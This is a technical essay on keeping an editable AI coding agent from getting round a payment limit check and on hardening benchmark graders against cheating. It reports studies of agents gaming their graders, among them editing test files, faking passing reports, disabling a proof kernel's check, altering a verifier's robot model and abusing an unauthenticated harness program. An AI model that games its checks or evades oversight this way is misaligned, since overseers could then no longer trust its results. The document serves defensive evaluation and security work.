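The whole program always counts as a slice, but not a useful one. No algorithm can always find the smallest slice, because it would have to recognise every case where two different pieces of code do the same thing. Weiser's method avoids this problem by tracking only which variables each statement reads and changes, and which branches control it. This is fast enough for practical use, but the slice can include code that has no real effect. When a program uses arrays or pointers (variables that hold the location of other data), the method usually has to include any code that might have an effect.

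Even precise slices tend to be large. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) covered every slice of 43 programs of up to 136,000 lines each. With the most precise method, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. At that rate, the average slice of a 60,000-line payments service would be nearly 20,000 lines.

A slice also covers only one program as it currently stands. The limit check's dependency closure, meaning the check and everything its behaviour depends on, directly or indirectly, is wider because it includes the settings files, stored approvals, outside libraries and build scripts. A slice also can't include code that the agent adds later, such as the nightly job that paid scheduled transfers without calling the check.

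The company therefore also has to identify what could affect a payment after the next edit. It should use the access rules to list every program and account that can read the bank key, write to the approval records, change the service's settings or replace its files. A person can often check these rules faster than 20,000 lines of code.

### Moving the check next to the bank key

The closure of the limit check includes the router, serializer, currency library, approval recorder, settings loader and bank client. The company could lock all of them, but the agent would then need permission for much of its ordinary work.

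Instead, the company could move the check and the bank credentials into a separate service whose code, settings and records the agent can't change. It would also have to get a new key from the bank and cancel the old one, because the editable program has had access to it. The main program would pass on each customer's request as it arrived, and the new service would read it with its own parser, which turns the text into data:

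```
def pay(raw_request):
    order = parse(raw_request)      # whole cents, euros only
    if order.amount > LIMIT and not use_approval(order):
        return "refuse"
    bank.send(order)
    return "sent"
```

The function `use_approval` looks for an approval that matches the transfer's exact number, amount and recipient, then marks it as used. If the parser or the approval lookup fails, `pay` stops before it reaches the bank. But if the bank connection fails after the approval is marked as used, an employee may have to approve the transfer again.

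| Component | How it can affect a payment now | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Router | Can send transfers to code that skips the check | Stays editable; code without the key can't pay |
| Serializer | Supplies the amount that the check sees | Stays editable; the new service reads the request itself |
| Currency library | Converts amounts and can change how comparisons work | Stays editable; the new service uses plain whole numbers |
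| Approval recorder | Reports whether an approval exists | The new service keeps its own approval records |
| Settings loader | Supplies the bank's address and the location of approvals | The new service has its own settings |
| Bank client | Can send an order without a verdict | Moves into the new service with the key |

The protected code might now be a few hundred lines long, but the safeguard still depends on the operating system, the build and release process, the bank, the administrators who can change the service, and any library the service uses, such as the one that encrypts its connection to the bank.

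Employees who approve transfers are in the closure too. If the agent can edit the approval page, a mistake could make the page show 1,200 euros when the transfer is for 12,000. The new service should therefore itself display the amount and recipient and confirm that the approver is an employee.

Supporting Swiss francs would add another dependency, because the service would need an exchange rate to decide whether 10,500 francs is more than 10,000 euros. If the agent can edit the table of rates, it can change the real limit. The company could give the service a protected source of rates. A fixed limit in francs would be simpler, but the company would have to set it low enough to allow for changes in the rate.

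The redesign guarantees P but not that customers' payments are correct. The main program could change the amount of a request from 500 euros to 5,000, or change the recipient, and neither change would require approval. If the company also wants to prevent this, the new service will have to receive requests directly from customers through code that the agent can't edit.

### Ways to cut a route

Security engineers call the redesign's basic method privilege separation. In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe it as running parts of an application with different levels of privilege. Their main example is OpenSSH, which lets people log in to remote computers. Separation reduced how much OpenSSH code ran with special privilege. It also protected against flaws in earlier versions, including some that were unknown when the separation was built.

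Dividing an existing program can be awkward. According to lecture notes from MIT, an OpenSSH process with full rights can pass an open file to a restricted worker process, but it can't pass a user's identity in the same way. After a successful login, OpenSSH therefore ends the worker, starts another, and transfers the encryption keys, message counters and waiting data to the new one. Payments are easier to separate because each request can be self-contained. Putting the payment service on its own machine would cost more than running it as a separate process, but the two parts would no longer share an operating system.

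Protected and unprotected code still have to communicate, and the safest interface accepts only simple data in a fixed form. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) uses such an interface for a mathematical search. The editable function receives a fixed list of numbers and returns a rank, while the simulation and scoring stay the same.

A locked evaluator can still give wrong results if it accepts unexpected types of data. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program to raise its score. AlphaEvolve can't modify the evaluation function, but the programs it generated could sometimes get a high score by returning a type of data that the function wasn't designed to handle. The locked payment comparison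 had a similar weakness when the currency library supplied its own money type. In both cases, the protected code should reject anything except the plain values it was written for.

The protected side should also recompute important results instead of accepting reports of them. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) lets agents edit the code that trains a model but measures every score outside that code, so agents can't raise their scores by printing better ones. *Agentic Autoresearch for Cell-Edge Power Control* (2026) checks the evaluator's digital fingerprint at every round and scores the winning program again on separate data, because a program chosen from many attempts may owe part of its score to luck. Atinafu and Cohen treat a mismatch between the reported and recomputed scores as evidence of a problem, and also use file fingerprints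 and access records as evidence.

The new payments service should read only one settings file, which it owns, so that the editable program can't override the service's settings through a second file or the startup command.

Errors and delays should also lead to refusal. *CORAL* (2026), a system in which several agents search for better solutions, stops each grader after 300 seconds by default and records no score. The experiments in *Permission Denied* (2026) don't start the agent if a required restriction can't be set up. Timeouts need extra care in payments because the main program might try again after an order has already gone out, so the new service should refuse to pay the same transfer number twice.

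### Listing what is forbidden or what may be edited

The company's deny rule is a forbidden list, so the agent can edit any file that isn't on it. With a permitted list, the agent can edit only the files that are on it. The difference matters most for files that nobody thought about. If a harmless file is missing from a permitted list, a developer soon finds out because the agent can't do its work, but a developer may not notice that a dangerous file is missing from a forbidden list, because everything appears to work.

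*When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) shows how much care it takes to protect settings by listing them. It describes an agent that can change its own configuration except for six protected settings, such as the folders it may write to and the people who may send it messages. For these two, the software must also search inside the values of other settings, because an agent could include a protected setting in a larger block of changes. The agent can change every other setting, including those that enable new tools. If a later version added another dangerous setting, the agent could change it until someone put it on the list.

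*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a permitted list within a file. A user marks the start and end of each block that the AlphaEvolve system may rewrite, and the rest of the code stays fixed. In one exercise from Google's guide, AlphaEvolve must fit 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. It can replace the whole method of placing the circles, but the scoring function and the check for overlaps are outside the marked block. A solution with overlapping circles scores minus infinity.

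Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) lets an agent edit only one file, `train.py`, which trains a small language model for five minutes. The agent repeatedly changes this file and keeps the changes that improve the result, completing about 100 experiments overnight. Limiting the agent to one file keeps its changes reviewable. A separate file, `prepare.py`, contains the data preparation and evaluation code. According to the *karpathy/autoresearch Reference Guide* (2026), that file stays fixed so that experiments remain comparable.

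Like path rules, a permitted list leaves a gap if only the editing tool enforces it, because it doesn't restrict shell commands. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) points out that an unrestricted shell command can read secrets, install packages and reach the network with all the user's privileges. Karpathy's instructions suggest disabling all permissions, so little enforces the "do not modify" label on `prepare.py`.

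*FML-bench* (2026) enforces its list more strictly. Agents can edit only the files named for each task, through a shared editor that screens every change. After the code runs, the system also checks that the protected files and the project's history are intact, and reverses the change if they aren't.

Both kinds of list control which text the agent may edit, but not what its code can do when it runs. Each *autoresearch* experiment runs the editable `train.py`, so keeping the evaluation code in a different file doesn't by itself separate it from the agent's code. Google's guide runs AlphaEvolve's candidates with Python's `exec` function, which on its own runs them inside the calling program. A company should use its permitted list to control edits and a separate process or machine to control running code.

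Permitted lists also work for network access. *Permission Denied* blocks every internet domain outside a fixed list of 205 that developers commonly need. A payments agent could probably work with far fewer, and its list shouldn't include the bank's address.

### A small core or a wide lock

The company could lock the whole closure immediately instead of building a new service. The lock would also cover dependencies that a narrower boundary might miss. But the Swiss franc task would then require approval for edits to the currency library, the serializer and the settings. The payments team would review many harmless changes and might start to approve them without reading closely.

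A wide lock also wouldn't stop the agent from writing a new file that uses the bank key. Whichever approach the company chooses, it has to move the key somewhere the editable program can't access.

A small core is easier to understand and test, and it leaves the agent free to edit most of the program. But the company has to build and run a second service and duplicate some code. If the agent changes the customer form and the new service's parser doesn't recognise the result, customers' payments will fail, and a developer from the payments team will have to update the parser. A mistake in the core could also defeat the property directly, so the company should keep its alerts and its comparison with the bank statement.

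Some properties have no convenient narrow point in the code where they can be enforced. For example, almost any page or report could break a rule that no customer may see another customer's transactions. The company could move enforcement into the database, so that each request returns only the current customer's records. If that isn't practical, locking a wide area of code may be better, despite the delays.

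For the payments service, I expect it would work best to lock the whole closure, build the core, and then release files once a new trace shows they can no longer affect P. These restrictions needn't hinder the work much, since Thaman's four hardening measures greatly reduced cheating with almost no drop in completed tasks.

### Separating the agent's code from its grader

Tests need a protection boundary too. A grader usually has to run the agent's code, and that code could change the tests around it or report a false result. Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, address this with SplitBench, a system for grading coding agents that separates three activities:

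1. **Work.** The agent works in its own environment. When it stops, SplitBench copies the files it changed in the folders meant for its work. Running programs, replaced system tools and edits to excluded test files stay behind.
2. **Execution.** For each test or group of tests, SplitBench puts the agent's files into a fresh environment with no network access. A small program called an adapter runs them on the test inputs and returns the outputs.
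3. **Judgement.** A trusted program called the Oracle compares those outputs with the expected answers, which never enter the other two environments.

In one task, the agent must extend a small programming language so that `"abcdef"[::2]`, which selects every second letter, produces "ace". The execution environment receives the expression but not the answer. Even if the agent's code takes over that environment, it can't pass by reporting that all tests passed, because the Oracle has to receive "ace".

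The Oracle accepts only data with the expected fields and within set size limits. A crash, a timeout or a malformed output counts as a failed test. SplitBench also keeps the credentials for the agent's language model in a separate relay, much as the redesigned payments service keeps the bank key.

Houlamy and colleagues took 202 tasks from two benchmarks, DeepSWE v1.1 and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and used Claude Opus 5.5 to convert 180 of them. The median conversion cost about $10. Of the other 22 tasks, 14 didn't suit the design, for example because the agent had to leave a service running or meet a speed target. The rest failed for reasons such as size limits or a faulty reference solution.

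Conversion needed careful review. A second agent found something to correct in 173 of the 180 conversions, and at least one security problem in 67 of them. In one conversion, the Oracle used a number from the agent's code to decide how much memory to reserve, so a huge number could have exhausted the computer's memory. Houlamy and colleagues then put a memory limit on every Oracle.

To check that its new graders matched the original ones, SplitBench ran both on the same files from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The graders agreed in 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons, or 98.7%. In five of the 18 disagreements, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve, the agent had changed or added test files, which SplitBench replaced with the originals. The last disagreement involved a program whose result depended on timing.

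The 98.7% figure excludes five tasks that couldn't be compared by copying files and seven other submissions that SplitBench wrongly rejected because they contained symbolic links. Counting all seven submissions as disagreements would lower the figure to 98.2%. Agents completed about as many tasks under SplitBench as under the original system, and took about as long.

Houlamy and colleagues also asked Opus 5.5 to pass each task without solving it. In one set of attempts, the model had a description of SplitBench's design. In the other, it could also read the grading code but not the hidden answers.

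| Result | Design description only | Grading code as well |
|---|---|---|
| Completed attempts | 139 | 168 |
| Rejected | 117 (84%) | 126 (75%) |
| Passed because the original tests were weak | 14 | 33 |
| Passed using answers that were already public | 7 | 5 |
| Passed with a faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Passed because of a conversion error | 1 | 1 |
| Passed through a flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |

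Most of the successful attacks exploited tests that accepted wrong work. One test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the answer file, so a file listing every number below ten million passed. Requiring the file to contain a single number fixes this. At least 34 of the 180 tasks had weak tests, and separating the grader didn't improve them.

The three faked implementations show another limit, which is that the Oracle checks the values it receives but not how the agent's code produced them. In one case, the agent had to add statistical functions to a library, and its code passed the work to a different library that already had them. Stricter tests or a code review could reject such a solution.

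The zero in the last row is encouraging but covers a limited set of attacks. The researchers told the attacker not to try to escape its container or attack the relay or the network controls, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped it. The safeguards still stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. In a separate check, the original graders accepted 230 of 429 scripted attacks and SplitBench accepted none, but a conversion could enter the study only if SplitBench rejected every scripted attack.

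The benchmark's protection is also partly incomplete by design. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench still relies on the original test program's report of whether old features work. An agent's code could forge that report, although the Oracle checks the new feature's actual outputs.

The payments company could use the same separation for its test of large transfers. It would run the agent's version of the main program in a fresh environment and keep the protected payment service and a stand-in for the bank outside that environment. The test would submit a 25,000-euro transfer without approval and fail if the stand-in bank received an order. The main program's report would not affect the result.

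Houlamy and colleagues leave several threats out of scope:

- **Flaws in the isolation software.** SplitBench relies on containers, which share the host computer's operating system. An agent that exploited a flaw in that system could cross every boundary.
- **Misuse of permitted services.** SplitBench controls which sites an agent can reach but not everything it does there. An agent could leave information on a permitted site for a later run.
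- **Hardware side channels.** Programs on the same machine can sometimes leak information through timing or competition for resources.
- **Weak tests.** The people who write a task are responsible for making its tests strict enough.
- **Published answers.** An agent may remember a public solution from training or find it on a permitted site.

Weak tests are probably the most common of these problems for the payments company. A grader whose only test is a 25,000-euro transfer would miss a currency library that lets 10,049 euros through, even if the grader were perfectly isolated.

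## How to check that the boundary holds

Suppose the payments company has moved its limit check and bank key into a separate service that the agent can't edit. A later change could still open a new way around the limit check. A developer might issue a second bank key for a refund tool, or a new release might connect the service to the test approvals. The company needs to check the boundary when it first sets it up and again after each change. It can trace what the agent can influence, try to send forbidden payments through the system, have an AI model attack it, or prove that part of the code is correct.

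### Tracing influence before a run

Unlike program slicing, which works backwards from a result, taint analysis starts from untrusted sources. It marks whatever comes from them and follows it forwards through the program to see whether it reaches anything sensitive.

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, apply taint analysis to benchmarks for AI agents. A benchmark task is a small version of the company's problem, because the agent may edit some files but must not affect the verifier that scores its work. BenchShield treats every run as the same sequence of stages. Someone sets up the environment, the agent works, its files pass to the verifier, the verifier assesses them, the benchmark collects the score, and logs and feedback go out. From earlier cases of cheating, the researchers derived seven requirements, which they call integrity dimensions:

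| Dimension | Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent can't see protected information | The answers are in a folder the agent can read |
| Authority | The agent can't control anything that belongs to the verifier | The agent can edit the evaluation script |
| Handoff | Only declared files pass from the agent to the verifier | The verifier also loads a settings file the agent left behind |
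| Reward provenance | The score comes from the verifier's own output | The benchmark reads the score from a file the agent can write |
| Failure handling | Crashes, timeouts and malformed results count as failures | A crashed test counts as a pass |
| Release and reset | Logs, feedback and leftover files don't leak secrets or affect later runs | One run's log shows the next agent the answers |
| Semantic adequacy | An accepted result means what the task's author intended | A test accepts a file that lists every possible answer |

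Software can check all of these except semantic adequacy, which requires judging what the task was for. Zheng and colleagues wrote the other six as a formal model and had a program explore its possible states. Safe configurations never reached a forbidden state, and an honest run could still finish. This shows that the rules are consistent with each other, but not that any real benchmark follows them.

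BenchShield analyses a task by reading its files and settings and building a graph. The nodes are files and programs, and the edges are operations such as reading, writing and submitting. It then marks four kinds of influence: control by the agent, protected information, failures, and leftovers from earlier runs. It reports a path whenever one of these influences reaches a place where it could break one of the rules.

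In the company's fraud task, for example, the editable file of past frauds would be marked as agent-controlled. The evaluation script reads that file, so the score would be marked too, even with the script locked.

BenchShield uses language models to look for facts that the code's structure doesn't show, such as whether a set-up file contains an answer. The models can add marks and edges but can't remove any, so their mistakes may cause false alarms but can't hide a path that the ordinary analysis found.

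The researchers tested BenchShield on three benchmarks where people had already traced the chains of steps agents used to cheat. It found 77% to 100% of the complete chains, compared with 23% to 94% for BenchJack, an earlier scanner running on the same model. The 100% comes from a benchmark whose 12 tasks are all variants of one environment. These figures combine five attempts at each task; in a single attempt, BenchShield found 66% to 95% on average. It was less accurate at naming the exact channel an agent had used, identifying it for 43% to 78% of the steps over five attempts. The comparison counts only the known chains each tool found, so it doesn't show how many false warnings they produced.

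In one of the missed steps, an agent that couldn't write to a protected folder discovered that the program managing its container accepted requests from inside the container without a password, so it had that program write the file. The verifier rejected the result, but the agent had still crossed the boundary. No analysis of the task's files could have found this route, because the program was part of the harness. Requiring a password would close it. The payments company should trace influence through the software that runs the agent as well as through the repository.

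### Finding out whether the agent used a route

An agent can still do honest work on a flawed task. In one benchmark task, agents had to work out which billing records belonged to the same customer. One agent did this from the records and another downloaded the answers from a public repository, and both got full marks.

To tell such runs apart, BenchShield combines the agent's record of tool calls with evidence from the software around it, such as which files reached the verifier and where the score came from. It then gives one of four verdicts. "Checked" means the run followed the rules and the evidence is complete. "Vector exposed" means the task has a route but nothing shows the agent used it. "Agent violation" means the agent used or tried to use a route. "Inconclusive" means evidence is missing or contradictory.

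| Kind of run | Checked | Vector exposed | Agent violation | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no route exposed | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, route exposed | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Cheating | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 |

BenchShield reached a verdict in 126 of the 144 runs and was right in 121 of those, or 96%. If the inconclusive runs count as failures, its accuracy falls to 84%. It never marked a cheating run as "checked", which matters most for safety, but it wrongly flagged three honest agents as cheating. The cheating runs replayed cheats that people had already identified, so the tool may do worse on new ones.

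A language model that was given only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was correct on about 36% of 40 runs, which is worse than guessing. These runs may have been unusually hard, since AI judges did much better on the short problems in EvilGenie. Still, a transcript can't show everything the verifier received.

Even records collected outside the agent can miss a violation that happens after the agent finishes. In one task, an agent had to write a program that made a simulated robot walk, jump and run. The agent edited only its own files, which was allowed. But when the verifier ran the program, the program changed the verifier's model of the robot, making the robot almost weightless so that nearly any movement passed. BenchShield caught this only because one of its AI auditors read the submitted program. The verifier could prevent such changes by running submitted code in a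 separate environment with its own copy of the model, much as SplitBench does.

The agents usually did some honest work before they cheated. The median first attempt to cheat came 60% of the way through the run, and the median first success came at 76%. An inspection before the run can therefore show that a route for cheating exists, but not whether the agent will take it.

Zheng and colleagues found cheating in 314 (69%) of the 456 runs they studied. They selected those runs from more than 31,000, and included some where people had asked the agent to cheat, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

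If the payments company finds that the nightly job can pay without calling the check, it has to close that exposed route even if it has never been used. It must also compare the bank statement with the approval records to find out whether forbidden payments have already gone out.

### What isolation can remove

Zheng and colleagues also worked out which of the recorded cheats each common form of isolation would have blocked. They counted a task as fixed on a dimension only if the protection blocked every recorded cheat that involved that dimension.

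| Protection | Share of exposed tasks fixed |
|---|---|
| Run the verifier in a separate environment | 82% to 95% on observation, authority, handoff and reward provenance |
| Hide the verifier's files until grading | Most of the same benefit on observation |
| Run the agent under an account with few privileges | About half on observation and authority |
| Make task files read-only | About a third on authority |
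| Restrict what programs can ask of the operating system | About 2% |
| Block network access | About 2% |

Read-only files, the protection closest to the company's original lock, prevented much less cheating than a separate verifier did. Many agents cheated without changing the locked files, either by changing the software environment around them or by putting the cheat in the work they submitted.

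None of the protections helped with failure handling or semantic adequacy. Running the verifier in a separate environment doesn't stop it from treating a crash as a pass or make a weak test stronger. Failure handling often completes a cheat that began elsewhere. Together, failure handling and reward provenance were the first step in only 5 of the recorded chains but the last step in 77. Making the verifier fail closed could therefore stop cheats whose first step nobody has found.

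The researchers didn't rerun the agents with each protection in place, and an agent that finds one route blocked may look for another. The low figure for blocking the network also reflects these benchmarks, where most cheating was local, so it would be a bad guide for the payments service, where the connection to the bank is the main thing to control.

An isolated verifier can also depend on something the agent submits. In one case, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks each proof. The verifier copied the agent's changes into its own environment and rebuilt the project from scratch, but those changes included a setting that turned off the kernel's check. The build accepted an invalid proof and the agent got full marks, even though the verifier's own code was intact and ran as written.

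Rejecting submissions that contain that setting would stop this cheat but not similar ones. A better defence is to check the finished proof again with tools and settings that the agent can't affect. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) describes a template for AI-written proofs that does this. It keeps the theorem statements in a separate folder and uses two independent tools to check the proofs against them. Similarly, Anthropic ran its computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem through a second kernel, confirmed that it used only Lean's standard axioms (statements accepted without proof), and compared the theorem with the version in Lean's main mathematics library.

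For the same reason, a customer's request to the new payments service may contain an amount and a recipient, but nothing that affects how the service checks them.

### Planted violations

A planted violation is a case that the safeguard ought to stop, which a team sends through the whole system to see whether it does. The payments company could do this in a copy of its system, with a stand-in for the bank. The first set might include:

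- 25,000 euros without approval, entered in the customer form, to reveal a change from cents to euros.
- The same transfer scheduled for the next day, to reveal a job that skips the check.
- 12,000 euros that an employee has rejected, to reveal code that treats a rejection as an approval.
- 10,000.01 euros without approval, to reveal a loose comparison.
- 12,000 euros under a number that has a sample approval in the test database, to reveal a wrong setting for where approvals are stored.
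- 12,000 euros while the approval records are unavailable, to reveal code that fails open.

No payment order should reach the stand-in bank in any of these cases, and each attempt should show up in the monitor. The copy has to use the live service's settings for everything except the bank's address, or testing it can't reveal mistakes in those settings. The company should also test ordinary payments that must succeed, because a service that refused everything would pass all six cases.

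The number of cases matters too. Suppose a safeguard misses a share *m* of violations, and the company sends *n* cases chosen at random. Then:

```
chance of seeing at least one miss = 1 - (1 - m)^n
```

With a 5% miss rate, 59 cases give a chance of 1 - 0.95^59, or about 95%. Lower miss rates need many more cases:

| Real miss rate | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing a miss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
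| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the safeguard stops all 59 cases, the company has good evidence that it misses fewer than about 5% of violations, but the safeguard could still miss some. At 200 forbidden requests a month, a 5% miss rate would let about ten through.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are a fair sample of the violations that could occur. Ordinary code usually gives the same result every time, so sending one transfer 59 times is hardly better than sending it once. Even varied cases can miss a narrow fault. The currency library that treats amounts within half a percent as equal lets through unapproved transfers from 10,000 to about 10,050 euros. If the company picked 59 amounts at random between 10,000 and 1,000,000 euros, the chance that any fell in that range would be only about 0.3%. Testing a single transfer of 10,000.01 euros would reveal the fault.

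The limit check follows a fixed rule, so the company should test it with cases chosen just above and below each boundary. Random sampling suits the fraud model better, since nobody can list in advance where a learned model will fail.

The company should send the cases after every change and compare the results with a fixed baseline. It should store the cases somewhere the agent can't read and vary details such as customer names and transfer numbers. Otherwise, the editable code might treat the test customer differently from real ones, because an agent special-cased it or a developer excluded test accounts from the ordinary rules.

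### Mutation testing

Running the tests against a deliberately broken copy of the check shows whether they can detect that fault. In mutation testing, a tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate fault, and runs the tests on every copy. If all the tests pass on a copy, they would probably miss the same mistake in real code.

The three basic tests of the limit each give a record directly to the check. One record is for 1,000,000 cents without approval, and the other two are for 1,000,001 cents, one with approval and one without.

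| Deliberate fault | Where it is | Do the tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| `>` becomes `>=` | Locked file | Yes, because exactly 10,000 euros no longer passes |
| The limit is ten times higher | Locked file | Yes, because 10,000.01 euros passes without approval |
| `not` disappears | Locked file | Yes, because both of the larger transfers get the wrong verdict |
| `has_approval` counts a rejection as an approval | Editable code | No, because no test uses a rejected transfer |
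| The serializer sends euros | Editable code | No, because no test runs the serializer |

If the company planted faults only in the locked file, the tests would catch them all and appear excellent, even though they miss both faults in the editable code, where the agent works. The company should therefore plant faults in every part of the program that its trace found on a route to the check.

Some changes have no effect, so no test can catch them. For example, `> 1_000_000` and `>= 1_000_001` are equivalent for whole numbers. No algorithm can recognise every such case, so a person has to review them. Running the tests hundreds of times is also slow. Testing 500 faults with a two-minute set of tests would take almost 17 hours on one machine, though a team can divide the work among several.

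Mutation testing changes existing code. It wouldn't add a new nightly job that makes payments without calling the check, so good results don't show that every payment path has a test.

### Repeated attack and repair

Planted violations and deliberate faults mostly cover mistakes that someone has thought of, and an attacker may find others. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to attack verifiers and repair the weaknesses they find.

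They first measured how common such weaknesses were. Three models tried to cheat on 1,860 benchmark tasks without seeing the verifiers' code, and they succeeded on 409, or 22%. Some tasks had several unrelated weaknesses, so fixing one left the others open. The researchers therefore repeat the search after each repair:

1. The system moves the verifier to a separate environment and passes it only a list of expected files from the agent.
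2. A model in the role of hacker reads the verifier's code and tries to get full marks without doing the task.
3. If it succeeds, another model, the fixer, repairs the verifier or shortens the list of files.
4. The system checks that honest work still passes. It reviews the repair, replays known good solutions and asks a fresh agent to solve the task.
5. The hacker attacks the repaired version.

The loop runs for up to 15 rounds. On Terminal Bench, a set of tasks that agents do through a command line, GPT-5.6 Luna was both the hacker and the fixer. Stronger models then attacked the finished verifiers. This tested whether a model available today can prepare tasks for more capable models. The table shows Claude Opus 5's success rate per attempt across 102 tasks. The last column is for honest attempts to solve the tasks.

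| State of the verifier | Cheated without hints | Cheated with published hints | Cheated after reading the verifier | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate environment only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 rounds | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 rounds | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 15 rounds | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

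A separate environment more than halved cheating when the attacker had no hints, but it hardly affected an attacker that could read the verifier. Zheng and colleagues' finding that a separate verifier removes most recorded routes therefore overstates the protection against an agent that keeps looking. The full loop did better, but an informed attacker still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts. Given three attempts at each task, it beat 71.6% of the verifiers at least once.

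The attackers had instructions to cheat, so these rates measure what a capable model can do, not what it will do in normal work. They are most relevant to a company that worries about sabotage or lets its agent read the code that evaluates it. The difference between 12.1% and 63.1% is also a good reason to hide that code from the agent, as long as the company doesn't rely on secrecy alone.

Repeating the search was worthwhile. For comparison, the researchers gathered up to 15 successful attacks on each separated verifier and then repaired it once, using the same checks to confirm that honest work still passed. Opus 5 still beat those verifiers in 83.3% of attempts when it could read them.

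A task that required the agent to fix a fault in Astropy, a library for astronomers, shows why. The verifier at first accepted the whole project folder, including the agent's own tests. The fixer changed it to accept only one file and added protected tests. The next attack used that file to replace the function the tests used to compare numbers, much as the currency library could change the meaning of `>` in the payments check. The fixer wrote a separate comparison function, but the hacker overwrote that too. The fixer then moved the comparison into the tests. Further rounds dealt with invented answers and skipped tests. Opus 5 succeeded in all three attempts on the version with a single repair but failed in all three on the final version.

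A repair can also block honest work. Without the checks in step 4, Opus 5's success at cheating after reading the verifier fell further, to 57.5%, but its honest success fell from 91.2% to 71.2%. One repair accepted all 11 known solutions, and only the fresh agent revealed that it would reject a new one that was just as good. The payments company should similarly test each tighter rule with kinds of legitimate payment that its current tests don't include.

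The results varied between benchmarks. On SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, Opus 5's success at cheating after reading the verifier fell only from 98.9% to 74.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest success fell noticeably, from 92.5% to 84.5%. On KernelBench, where agents speed up programs for graphics chips, Opus 5's rate of cheating without hints fell from 93.1% to zero, but an attacker that had read the verifier still succeeded 81.1% of the time.

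The payments company could run the same kind of loop in its test copy. The hacker would try to get an unapproved order above 10,000 euros to the stand-in bank by changing only editable code. Success is easier to judge here than in most benchmark tasks, because the company only has to check whether the order arrived. If the hacker finds nothing, the company learns only that this model didn't find a way within its budget.

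### What a proof covers

A proof can cover every case, while tests and attacks cover only a limited number. Until recently, proofs about real software took experts so long that few companies considered them. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

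The project started from existing fuzz tests, which give a library huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether any make it crash. Each test has an entry point where the input goes in. For 239 entry points, Claude proved that the compiled program exits normally for every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Where Claude found and repaired bugs, the proof applies to the repaired version.

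The proofs are far too long for anyone to read. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts them at about 180 million lines in total, or some 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. The kernel of a proof checker called Rocq confirms each step, so people only have to read what the proofs state and what they assume.

The proofs assume that the program does one thing at a time, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on a processor and a version of Linux that behave as the researchers modelled them. They also cover only the chosen entry points. If a developer edits the surrounding code to call the library in another way, or to run it in several threads at once, the proof may no longer apply, even though the library has not changed. Such edits can make a locked check ineffective in the same way.

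A program that never crashes can still do the wrong thing. A serializer that sends euros instead of cents runs perfectly and could satisfy a no-crash proof. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines a logic bug as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work, and notes that such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The payments company would have to write its rule down explicitly before anyone could prove it:

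```
For every request r:
  if pay(r) sends the bank an order above LIMIT,
  then use_approval returned true for exactly that order.
```

This statement covers every request that editable code could make, which is what robust safety requires. It is also about a few hundred lines of code instead of the whole program, so the proof should be manageable. But P follows from it only if several things outside those lines are true:

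- No other program has a working bank key.
- The approval records contain only decisions that employees really made.
- The bank reads amounts in cents.
- The service handles one request at a time.

The last assumption is easy to break by accident. If two copies of the service run at once, both may look up the same approval before either marks it as used, and the company then pays twice on one approval. An agent with access to the deployment settings might add a second copy to cope with heavy traffic. The company could lock the number of copies, or it could have the database find and mark an approval in a single step that nothing can interrupt, and prove the rule for that version.

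Someone should write such a list for every proof and note who can change each assumption. An Ethereum Foundation review of proofs about SP1, a system for showing that a program ran correctly, shows how long the list can be. Some of the assumptions are common to most such proofs, such as that the Lean kernel is correct and that the processor's official specification was translated accurately. Others are particular to SP1, including that certain lookup tables are correct and that its memory is consistent.

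A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler is correct. Claude's proofs avoid this assumption by covering the compiled program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives the same reason for proving things about compiled programs on x86, the kind of processor in most servers. Such a proof would also cover anything that a compiler like Thompson's had added. The company would still need to compare digital fingerprints to confirm that its servers run the program that the proof covers.

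As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in choosing what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Claude Opus 5.5 turned part of Anthropic's software into a formal model and produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs. They consider this a real success at finding bugs, but not evidence that the software is correct, because a proof verifies only its own model and specification. Their company sells verification services, so they benefit from making this point, but the payments example supports it.

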